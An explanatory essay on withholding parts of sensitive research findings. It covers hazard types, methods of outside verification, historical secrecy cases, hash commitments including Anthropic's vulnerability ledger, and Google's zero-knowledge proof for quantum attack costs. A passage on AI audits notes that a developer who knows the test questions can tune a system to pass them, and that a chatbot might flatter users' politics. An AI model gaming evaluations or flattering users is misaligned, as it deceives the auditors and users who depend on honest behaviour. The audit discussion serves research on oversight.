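# Choosing what to withhold from a sensitive research finding: its existence, methods, results or artifacts

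## The parts of a finding and the ways outsiders can check it

Researchers normally publish a discovery in enough detail for others to check it and build on it. For some discoveries this is risky, because the details that let a colleague confirm the work can also let someone else use it to cause harm. Biologists have faced this problem with dangerous microorganisms, and computer security researchers with flaws in widely used software. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have faced it since the late 2010s. Besides publishing everything or nothing, a researcher can announce only that the finding exists, publish the results without the methods, or describe the methods in full but withhold the data, code or biological samples.

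Each of these choices also takes something away from honest readers. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommends that researchers give clear and complete information about their data and computational methods, so that others can repeat the analysis. But the ease of reproducing a capability from the available papers, models and code is also one of the things that make misuse easier, according to Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019), which studied software that generates or alters audio, video, images and text.

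The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a 2018 statement of principles, calls for AI research to stay open and accessible to all, but also advises restricting dissemination when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) present these two positions together in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*.

### Existence, result, method and artifacts

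Suppose a fairground stall sells wrapped boxes at one price and lets customers shake a box before they choose. A small research group records the sound of boxes being shaken and trains a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to name what is inside. The network correctly names the contents of 400 out of 500 boxes that were not used in training. If the method becomes public, the worst outcome is that the stallholder loses his best prizes to cheats.

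The *existence* of this finding is the bare fact that a computer can tell what is in a wrapped box from its sound. The *result* is what the group claims to have shown, including that the computer was right 400 times out of 500. The *method* is the description of how they did it, from placing the microphone to training the network. The *artifacts* are the things the group used or produced: the labelled recordings, the code, the boxes and the network's *weights* (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, counts only digital objects as artifacts, but in biology a sample in a freezer is an artifact too.

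The parts overlap somewhat. Publishing a result reveals that the finding exists, and anyone who has the model weights can measure much of the result themselves. Researchers can also disclose each part in more or less detail. For example, they can describe a method in one paragraph or forty pages.

### What a misuser gets from each part

Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the dangers into three hazards, loosely following an earlier typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An *attention hazard* arises when research directs people towards an idea that increases risk. It matters for adversaries who had not realised that a new technology could serve their ends, like the customer who has shaken boxes for years and never thought of bringing a microphone. A *data hazard* comes from detailed information or outputs, including blueprints, models and code as well as datasets. These help people who have some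 technical ability but lack access to first-rate researchers. A *product hazard* is software that people can use for harm without modifying it. If the group put its network into a free phone app, customers with no skill could cheat, as could those who barely cared about winning and did it for fun.

A finding's existence on its own carries little more than an attention hazard. The method and most of the artifacts carry a data hazard. Model weights are close to being a product hazard, because someone with modest programming skill can wrap them in an app. The result adds some risk beyond that of existence alone, though it looks harmless compared with the method and artifacts. The two authors note that a scammer may have to convince a superior that a technique works well enough to justify the cost, and a published success rate of 80% would help him make that case.

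A misuser who knows about a capability still has to turn it into something usable, and then find it worth continuing. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video as it plays, had existed for three years by 2019 without anyone developing an easy product from it. Its makers had withheld their code. For well over a year, only people with some expertise could make good synthetic portraits, but then websites appeared that produced a face for any visitor. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this widening of access an access ratchet, because people can rarely undo it. Their two illustrations come from one field and cannot establish how long missing code delays a determined misuser. Lack of demand might explain the slow spread of Face2Face just as well.

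Precautions against one hazard can also hinder precautions against another. Keeping quiet about voice cloning limits the attention hazard, but telephone companies may not build defences against it until the public starts to worry.

### What to release, when, and to whom

Ovadya and Whittlestone break the release decision into content, timing and distribution.

- **Content.** An author can release a fully runnable system, a modifiable system, source code, training data, trained models, a paper or concept, or ideas for harmful uses. Most of these come in weaker and stronger versions.
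- **Timing.** An author can release at once, or set a date that leaves defenders time to prepare. She can hold the work back and reassess the risk at intervals, say every two months. She can wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique. In a *staged release* she brings out successively more powerful systems, on a timetable or as events allow.
- **Distribution.** Material can go to the public, or to people who ask and whom the author approves one by one. An auditor can clear people for everything at a given safety level. Research groups can also share a repository within a community they trust.

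An author can combine these options freely. The stall group could publish its paper today, lend the recordings to acoustics laboratories that ask for them, and withhold the weights until the stallholder has changed his boxes. The menu does not rank the options. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe later built a framework for weighing how much a release helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

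Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few AI researchers always publish runnable systems. Researchers also often leave out models, data or code that a straightforward replication would require, frequently for practical or commercial reasons, so a gap in a paper is poor evidence that its authors saw a danger.

### Six kinds of outside check

A claim can be wrong in several ways. The stall group may have committed fraud by making up its 500 boxes. A coding mistake may have made its scoring script count boxes from the training set. The group may have drawn a wrong inference. For example, if one assistant with a gentle wrist shook all the soft toys, the network may have learned to recognise the assistant. Or the work may be sound but fail to generalise beyond boxes from one supplier. The available checks differ in what they require and in which of these errors they can expose.

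| Check | Parts it needs | Fraud | Coding slip | Wrong inference | Result that does not generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility review | Result, preferably with method | Crude cases | Rarely | If the method reveals it | As a suspicion |
| Reanalysis | Result and data | If the data look odd | If it lies in the original analysis | Often | Only within the data |
| Reproduction | Result, method, data and code | If the data do not yield the reported numbers | If someone also reads the code | No | No |
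| Replication | A precise result, usually the method | Yes, without identifying it | Yes, without identifying it | If the new design removes the cause | Yes, in a new setting |
| Black-box testing | Result and use of a running system | If performance is overstated | If it inflated the score | Sometimes | For the inputs tried |
| Inspection of code or weights | The code or the weights | If they do not match the paper | Yes, in code | Often, with weights | In part |

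*Plausibility review* means judging a claim by comparing it with existing knowledge, without repeating the research. People are fairly good at it. The SCORE programme, a large US-funded study of published social and behavioural science, had people forecast which findings would hold up in new studies. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two ways of collecting forecasts reached success rates of 76% and 78% on their best measures, while roughly half of the retested papers held up. Those claims came from ordinary journal papers, which describe their methods, so a reader who has only the result has much less to go on.

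*Reanalysis* applies a different but reasonable analysis to the original data. SCORE calls the property it tests robustness. An outsider who sorted the stall recordings by assistant might notice the gentle wrist. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. The Center for Open Science reports that 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin and 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. A mismatch may reflect a defensible choice by either analyst.

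*Reproduction* means obtaining the same result again from the authors' data and code. A reproduced result can still be wrong, because a second researcher who runs the same faulty script gets the same faulty answer, as the National Academies warn. Much of the value of reproduction comes from the sharing it requires, which lets outsiders read the code and find errors. In one case the Academies cite, an economist's attempt to reproduce earlier results exposed errors in a statistics program that many researchers in the field used. The Academies also find that a traditional methods section does not tell others enough to repeat a result produced by complex computation on large datasets. SCORE's attempts at reproduction succeeded most often where authors had shared both data and code.

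*Replication* tests the same claim in a new study, with newly gathered data or a newly built system. It needs none of the original artifacts, and the National Academies allow it to use different methods from the original. That independence makes it the best of the six at exposing invented data, but a failed replication is hard to interpret. A laboratory study involves hundreds or thousands of choices that nobody writes down, such as whether someone shook a flask or stirred it, and any of them might matter. The National Academies therefore treat a failed replication as a reason to investigate further. If the finding concerns a dangerous capability, a team that replicates it by building its own system also gains that capability.

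The Academies distinguish these two words by whether new data are used. They cite a 2018 review by Lorena Barba, which found that some disciplines don't distinguish the words and others reverse them. ACM also reversed them in the badges it began attaching to computing papers in 2016. Its Publications Board later voted to swap the definitions, according to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, but badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep the old scheme.

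The last two checks apply when the finding includes a working system. In *black-box testing* the outsider chooses inputs and studies outputs, without seeing code or weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for auditing an AI system, because it gives concrete evidence about that particular system. A sceptic who brought a hundred boxes of her own to the stall group would soon expose an invented 80%, but she could not show that no box would ever fool the network. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

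In an *inspection of code or weights*, an outsider can read the code and find the slip in the scoring script. They can also use the weights to trace what the network responds to, or train the network further to see whether hidden abilities surface. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Testers may find no flattery in many conversations, but it would be stronger evidence if nobody could tell from the model's internal state whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal.

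Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect that giving outside evaluators deeper access to a model will reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. They also warn that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked. Developers can limit that risk by letting outsiders run such analyses remotely, on weights that stay on the developer's servers.

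### From full secrecy to full publication

An author can tell nobody about a finding, announce only that it exists, or publish the result without the method. She can also publish both the result and the method but withhold data, materials, code or weights, or she can publish everything. Ranking these options from least to most disclosure is convenient, but the ranking fails once artifacts are considered.

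An author can release weights without training data, or training data without weights. Someone with the stall network's weights could run, attack and retrain it, yet might never learn that one assistant had shaken all the soft toys. Someone with only the recordings and notes could discover this but couldn't test the trained network. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also separate access to the model from access to the materials behind it. Their black-box, grey-box (a partial view of the internals) and white-box (full weights and architecture) levels each include the one before, while training data, source code and documents fall under a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues likewise treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it as separate, though they combine them into three levels for convenience.

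Readers can't tell from the term "white-box access" alone which artifacts auditors saw, because its definition varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says white-box access typically excludes it.

Outsiders can also sometimes check a result without knowing the method. If someone claims to have found the factors of 8,051 and publishes 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the claim. The sceptic with her hundred boxes can do a similar check, though her answer is statistical rather than certain. Private data produce another exception to the order. Economists who work from a restricted database that keeps growing may be unable to rebuild a colleague's exact dataset, and the National Academies describe such work as open to replication but not to reproduction.

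The parts can't be ranked in a single order of hazard either. A free phone app would let every customer at the fair cheat and test the claim, without revealing how the group built the network. A full written method with no code would help a rival laboratory but hardly anyone at the fair.

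## Keeping a finding secret, or announcing only that it exists

A group that keeps its finding secret can still have it checked, but it chooses who checks it. Colleagues can read the code or rerun the experiment. Governments also call on scientists with security clearances, such as the members of JASON, a group of academics who have advised the US government on secret technical problems since 1960. Inspectors can sometimes enter without an invitation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, one member state can demand an inspection of a site in another. These checkers are few, and they mostly see what their host decides to show them.

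Keeping a finding secret excludes outsiders more completely than publishing a paper without its code. Readers of that paper can ask its authors for the code, and complain publicly if they don't answer. People who have never heard of a finding can't ask for anything or object to the secrecy. Whatever outsiders eventually learn about secret research usually comes years later, from the people who kept it secret.

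### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, either by hand or over a secure line. Public-key cryptography makes this unnecessary. The recipient creates a pair of keys, publishes one that anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps secret the other, which is the only key that can decrypt them.

In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another. GCHQ classified all of it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the same idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT followed in 1977 with the RSA algorithm, which is essentially Cocks's method. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing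 of the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and GCHQ did not acknowledge it until 1997. The idea therefore stayed out of public view for six years after Ellis's paper and Cocks's method for four, while GCHQ's part in the work stayed officially secret for 27.

GCHQ lost most of the credit, and the MIT group patented RSA. Secrecy may also have kept the agency from using its own discovery. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that GCHQ hesitated to adopt the method because it was unsure the method was foolproof. A newsletter is thin evidence about how an intelligence agency works inside, but the doubt would make sense. Cocks's scheme is safe only if there is no fast way to factor very large numbers, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. Confidence comes from many people trying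 to find one and failing. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a challenge from the MIT group that required readers to factor a 129-digit number, and it went unsolved until 1994, when about 600 volunteers pooled their computers. GCHQ could set such problems only for its own staff and close allies.

Others also did more with the idea. The claim reported by the US Department of Defense covers the Diffie-Hellman key exchange and RSA, but not digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message. Diffie and Hellman introduced digital signatures along with public keys.

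Ellis defended the secrecy in a history he wrote for GCHQ in 1987. He argued that most scientists want to be the first to publish because their work gains its value by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it. That is a reasonable position for an agency that both makes and breaks codes. In this case, secrecy kept the idea from adversaries for at most six years, since after 1976 they could read it in a journal.

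The long silence also made GCHQ's story hard to check once it came out, because no public record from the 1970s fixed the date of the work. The agency put a paper on the internet, the first of six written between 1970 and 1987. Sources disagree even on the date of that release. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, gives 1 December 1997, but *Going to War over Prime Numbers* gives 16 December. The second article adds that the papers show an astonishing parallel with academic research "if authentic and complete". That proviso is absent from the newspaper version, Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, which reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Diffie had private grounds for believing it, since he had heard rumours of the British work and had gone to see Ellis in 1982, according to Steven Levy's 1999 article in *Wired*.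 Years after the first release, GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's papers from 1970, as The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* describes, but because outsiders first saw them decades later, the papers alone cannot establish when they were written.

### MIRI and non-disclosure by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on preventing catastrophe from AI systems smarter than people. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI still published some papers, but it withheld most results from a set of research directions it had begun in 2017.

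Soares gave several reasons for the new policy. MIRI was trying to better understand how intelligent systems work at a basic level, and such an insight might also help someone build a more powerful AI. Researchers found that they thought more freely when they could tell a colleague about an idea without first deciding whether it should be public. The policy let them leave that decision until somebody proposed to publish. His other reasons had little to do with danger. Writing for outsiders takes time, and he doubted that they would gain much from half-worked notes. He accepted that the policy might disappoint or inconvenience many people interested in AI safety research.

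Two years later, in December 2020, Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, reported limited progress on the directions begun in 2017. His update included Soares's view that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI's leaders began looking for other plans.

Organisations rarely volunteer such a judgement about their own secret work, and no outsider could have obtained it otherwise. But the update did not describe the ideas that had failed. Readers cannot tell whether the approach was wrong or too few people had tried it, and another group could unknowingly spend years on the same approach. Donors had to judge MIRI by its earlier publications and their trust in its staff.

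None of this shows that the policy was a mistake, since the research might have failed just as badly in the open, and MIRI did not blame the secrecy. Withholding the private notes did what Soares intended if they contained something that would have sped up AI development, but no outsider could confirm whether they did.

### Admitting that a record exists

Unlike GCHQ, MIRI had at least disclosed that its research existed. Lawyers in the United States have argued for half a century about how much such an admission matters. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The agency can withhold records under a list of exemptions, including one for classified information. A requester who sues then has to argue about records she has never seen against an opponent who has read them.

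Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, and defended its refusal in general terms. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington objected that this gave Vaughn nothing specific to contest and left the judge to read through a mass of documents unaided. It required the government to itemise what it was withholding and to tie each refusal to a particular document or passage. Lawyers now call the resulting list a Vaughn index. A requester can use it to argue, for example, that the exemption claimed for the ninth item does not fit that kind of report. The judge can then call for that one document and read it in private. Otherwise the court has to rely on the agency's own description of its files, and an index does not guarantee that the description is honest.

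An agency can avoid the index if it does not have to admit that it has any records to list. In the mid-1970s Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, asked the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for records of its attempts to persuade news organisations not to report on the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. Lawyers have called this a Glomar response ever since.

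In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976) the same appeals court accepted that an agency might need to answer in this way, but required the CIA to explain in a public sworn statement, in as much detail as it could, why even confirming that the records existed would do harm. Phillippi could then challenge that explanation before the judge looked at any secret evidence. Back in the lower court, the government gave up its position and released some of the records, so the two sides could argue about the records themselves and not only about the refusal to confirm that they existed. In 1981 the appeals court upheld the government's decision to withhold the rest.

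A Glomar response protects a secret only if the agency uses it consistently. If the CIA said "no such records" whenever there were none and "we cannot say" only when there were some, every refusal would confirm that records existed. The same reasoning gives some support to a blanket policy like MIRI's. If an organisation withholds only its dangerous results, an attentive reader can tell from its silence when it has found one, which isn't possible if the organisation is silent about most of its work.

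A researcher who announces only that she has a finding lets her critics ask for evidence, compare the claim with what they know and take note if she refuses to answer. She also hints to rivals that the problem has a solution. But her critics have no judge who can read her notes in private. If she later publishes the details, they may wonder whether she had them at the time or worked them out afterwards.

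### Anagrams and sealed envelopes

Scientists had a remedy for that last doubt long before computers. In the summer of 1610, Galileo saw through his telescope what looked like three bodies in a row at Saturn. He wanted to keep observing without losing the credit, so he sent correspondents a string of 37 jumbled letters. Johannes Kepler rearranged them into a clumsy Latin greeting to the twin children of Mars and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. In November, Galileo gave the solution, *altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, or "I have observed the highest planet to be triple."

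Kepler's sentence uses the same 37 letters as Galileo's, if u and v count as one letter, so an anagram does not tie its author to one claim. Had Galileo changed his mind in October, he could have announced two moons of Mars and pointed to the same string as proof. That claim would have been correct, since Mars has two moons, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877. The anagram instead supported Galileo's priority for an observation he had misunderstood. He thought Saturn was triple because his telescope was too weak to show the shape of its rings, as Christiaan Huygens worked out in the 1650s.

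Robert Hooke used a shorter puzzle for his law of springs. In 1676 he printed the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*, in alphabetical order, and in 1678 he revealed that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". Fourteen letters gave little protection, because a rival who already suspected the law and guessed Hooke's wording could have confirmed the guess by counting letters.

The Academy of Sciences in Paris offered sealed envelopes instead. An author deposited an envelope, and the Academy recorded the date and kept it shut until the author asked to have it opened. Antoine Lavoisier deposited a note in November 1772 stating that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and had it opened the following May. An envelope hides even a very short text, and the author cannot swap the text later. However, everyone has to trust the Academy, and somebody has to remember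 to have the envelope opened.

Wolfgang Doeblin, a young mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a packet on random processes from the front in February 1940. He killed himself that June as German troops closed in on his unit. When the Academy opened the packet in May 2000, it found results that anticipated part of the calculus Kiyosi Itô had developed independently in the 1940s. Other mathematicians had been unable to check or use Doeblin's results for sixty years, and had redone the work without them.

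### Hash commitments

A modern author can have the benefits of the envelope without the Academy. She uses a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a change of one comma gives a completely different one, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text. To make a commitment, she takes her message *m*, draws a long random value *r*, joins the two end to end and publishes

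c = H(r || m)

where H is the hash function and || stands for the joining. Later she opens the commitment by publishing *r* and *m*. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with *c*.

Cryptographers want two properties from this. *Hiding* means that *c* gives an outsider no usable information about *m*. *Binding* means that the author cannot find a different message, with any random value, that produces the same *c*. Hooke's anagram hid its message only weakly, and Galileo's was not binding because its letters could also spell a different message.

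The group that trained a network to hear what is inside fairground boxes could commit to its score of 400 out of 500 with a toy hash function, which squares a number, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder. If the group hashes only the score, it publishes 432, the remainder for 400². The stallholder knows that the score must lie between 0 and 500, so he puts all 501 possibilities through the function, finds that only 400 gives 432, and learns the score within minutes. He can do this without reversing the function because there are few enough possible messages to try them all.

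The group therefore draws a random four-digit number, 2718, and puts it in front of the score to make 2718400. It publishes the new remainder, 2852. The stallholder can no longer find the score by searching, because every score from 0 to 500 gives 2852 when paired with some four-digit number. When the group is ready, it publishes 2718 and 400, and he can check that they give the same remainder.

The toy hides the score well but does not bind the group to it. If the group later decides that 450 would sound better, it can search for a four-digit number to pair with 450. One such number is 1222, because 1222450 also leaves 2852.

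Real hash functions prevent this by having far more possible outputs. The standard function SHA-3-224 has 2²²⁴, and the best general method for finding two texts with the same hash would take around 2¹¹² attempts, or about 5 × 10³³. A real *r* is also much longer than four digits. If it has 128 random bits, someone testing a trillion values a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all against a single guess at the score.

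A hash does not by itself show when it was made. A printed book established the date for Hooke, and the Academy's records did so for Lavoisier, but a hash in a private file could have been computed yesterday, so the author has to put it where other people will see it and keep copies. For this reason Surety, a company that certifies documents, began printing a hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times* in 1995. Readers also need to know how many commitments the author has made, because a forecaster who hashes both "the bill will pass" and "the bill will fail" can reveal whichever turns out to be right and never mention the other.

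### The Mythos Preview commitments

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Its researchers wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99% of them still unpatched. Publicly describing an unpatched flaw helps anyone who wants to attack it, so in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discussed many of the flaws only in general terms. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify, and to hold themselves to account they published commitments.

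Carlini and colleagues published fifteen SHA-3-224 hashes, each of a report or a working demonstration. The findings included attacks on web browsers and operating systems, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the affected party had time to respond, and no later than 90 plus 45 days after that party received the report.

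They explained the hashes by citing *pre-image resistance*, the difficulty of recovering a text from its hash, and added that for similar reasons they could not later reveal a different text. That second guarantee, called binding, depends instead on *collision resistance*, the difficulty of finding two texts with the same hash. An author who wants to cheat can choose both texts, which is easier than matching a hash someone else has fixed. Both tasks are infeasible for SHA-3-224, so the slip makes no practical difference.

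The commitments did little to answer the critics. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews, and that it was hard to gauge how much the findings mattered without the details. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) pointed out that without a false-alarm rate, outsiders could not know whether the published cases were typical. A hash cannot settle either point. Carlini and colleagues themselves noted that a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Opening a commitment shows what its author had written by a certain date, but not whether it is true.

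On 17 July 2026, 101 days after the announcement, the copy of the post on Anthropic's website still listed all fifteen hashes, and none had visibly been replaced by a document. One hash was for a report on a certificate-checking flaw that had become public on the day of the announcement. This does not prove that a promise was broken, because the 135-day limit ran from the date of each report, and the list does not give those dates.

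Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun a much larger set of commitments. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list on 23 May that the company had launched a public record the day before, with 1,596 flaws already reported to the software's maintainers. Its ledger holds one hash for each finding from Mythos Preview and other Claude models that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Before the report goes out, outsiders see only the hash and a date. Afterwards they also see the flaw's severity. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the full text so that anyone can recompute the hash.

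About three weeks after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He counted 27 opened findings, the same number as at the start. Ten sealed findings had already passed Anthropic's 90-day limit, and 168 more would reach it within a month. He also complained that the policy was unclear, since one passage promised details after 90 days or on the release of a patch, whichever came first, and another called for a wait of 45 days after a patch. A public list of sealed commitments lets outsiders check, as Garrity did, whether their author is opening them, although a sealed commitment cannot show whether a flaw is real.

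By 2 November the ledger held 7,349 entries. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew that they had patched 629 of them. The dashboard lists public security advisories for 98 separate findings, so Anthropic had opened at least that many commitments, a little over 1% of the ledger. The number may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without issuing an advisory. Many of the sealed entries were still within their disclosure period.

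The evidence that the flaws were real came from people Anthropic had allowed to see them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. This partly answers Schneier's request for a false-alarm rate, though Anthropic chose which findings to send and prioritized the more serious ones. Another 3,225 had gone to maintainers without that review. Maintainers who released a patch provided a further, more independent check.

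The ledger has technical gaps too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each hash, such as the project, the time of creation and a description of the flaw, but no random value. Anyone trying to guess the hashed text would have to reproduce it word for word, and it is long, so the omission probably exposes nothing. Still, a random value would be easy to add, and secrecy would then no longer depend on the length of the text. Anthropic also found that many of its reported findings were duplicates, and its totals for November were lower than those for October. Two different descriptions of the same flaw produce unrelated hashes, so an outsider who had counted the hashes would have counted some flaws twice.

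Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first displayed it. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* (2026), an entry on Craft CMS, a program for running websites, the maintainer received the report and released a patch on 18 February. Anthropic committed to the report's text on 8 May and revealed it on 20 May. It announced the ledger on 22 May, when the text was already public, so the commitment gave readers who learned of the ledger then no proof of an earlier date.

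Anthropic says it never removes a hash, which stops it from quietly dropping a claim that turned out to be wrong. But it can withdraw a commitment before revealing its text, for instance if it has retracted the finding. The ledger then keeps the hash and date, struck through, but outsiders have no text to check against the hash.

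## Proving a claim without showing the finding

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets readers verify a precise statement about a secret without learning anything else about the secret, whereas a hash commitment does not show that the hidden text is true. In March 2026 a team at Google kept an attack on widely used cryptography secret but used a zero-knowledge proof to publish what computing resources the attack would need.

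### Convincing a sceptic without explaining

Suppose the fairground stallholder has two boxes that sound identical to him, and the research group claims its network can tell them apart. He shakes each box once in front of the microphone and says which is which. Then he goes behind a curtain, tosses a coin to choose a box, shakes it and asks the group which one it was. He does this 20 times. If the network couldn't tell the boxes apart, the group would have to guess, and it would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so 20 right answers convince him. He still has no idea how the network does it, because each answer told him only which box he had shaken, which he already knew.

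The doubter could even have written out the whole exchange himself, both questions and answers. Cryptographers define zero knowledge in roughly this way, because someone who could have produced the conversation alone can't have learned anything from it. The example works only if the doubter follows the rules, since he could secretly shake a third box and learn which of the two it resembles. Practical schemes have to prevent such cheating.

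Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described proofs of this kind in 1985. Other cryptographers soon extended the idea to any statement that a computer could check quickly if it had the secret. One everyday use is proving to a website that you are over 18 without giving your date of birth. Google released free software for such age checks in 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*).

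A bystander at the stall has less reason to be convinced, because the stallholder and the group might have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. An author who wants to convince the public can't play the game separately with every reader. Instead, she can put her own material through a hash function and use the output to choose the questions. She can't predict the output before computing it, so she can't easily arrange to be asked only what she can answer. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

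### Google's estimate for breaking elliptic-curve keys

Much public-key cryptography now relies on elliptic curves. For this purpose, a curve is a large set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. The user picks a secret number *k* and adds a fixed public point to itself *k* times to get another point, which is her public key. Computing the public key is quick, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover a 256-bit *k* from it. A large enough quantum computer could do so with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use a curve called secp256k1, so someone with such a machine could forge their users' signatures and take their money.

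No such machine exists yet, so people who have to replace this cryptography want to know how big it would need to be. Researchers count the *logical qubits* it would need, which are units of error-corrected quantum memory each made of hundreds of physical qubits, and the *Toffoli gates* it would have to run, which are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

On 31 March 2026, Google Quantum AI and its co-authors announced two designs in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits as the new designs. Another earlier design needed only 1,100 qubits but more than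 100 billion gates.

Google's team had previously published its circuits in full, including those for breaking RSA. This time it withheld them. Babbush and colleagues argued that defenders need to know what resources an attack requires, because if they overestimate them they will be tempted to put off a slow and difficult repair, while only an attacker needs the detailed design. They cited the practice of keeping software flaws under embargo while the makers fix them. Such embargoes usually last a few months, but researchers often extend them when a repair is hard. Bitcoin is very hard to repair because it has no central authority and its users must agree on any change.

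Publishing the figures alone would have caused a different problem, because an unsupported claim that thieves will soon be able to empty a cryptocurrency's accounts can undermine the trust its value depends on, even if the claim is false. Babbush and colleagues wanted sceptics to be able to check their claim. In a public statement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had also engaged with the US government. They urged other research teams to disclose such results in the same way.

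### From a secret circuit to a public proof

The team proved a statement about only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. The attack repeats this step many times.

1. The team wrote a quantum circuit for point addition, a list of at most 17 million operations. It used only kinds of operation that an ordinary computer can simulate, so that testing the circuit would not require a quantum computer.
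2. It published the circuit's SHA-256 hash as a commitment.
3. It fed the circuit's own bytes into a generator of pseudo-random numbers, which produced 9,024 test inputs.
4. A checking program simulated the circuit on every test input and compared each answer with the correct sum. It also counted the qubits and gates. The program was written to stop if it found a wrong answer or a count above the stated limit.
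5. The team ran this program inside SP1, a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*. This is a simulated computer that produces a proof of its own work, showing that a known program ran to the end on some hidden input and gave a certain public output.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates the last step with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the answer, 5. Anyone can verify that the program ran correctly without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's secret input was a circuit instead of two numbers, and the computation took billions of steps. SP1 proves a long computation in pieces of about four million instructions and combines them. The proofs of the pieces don't yet hide their inputs, so the team wrapped the result in another kind of proof that does. The finished proof is short enough to print in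 a blog post.

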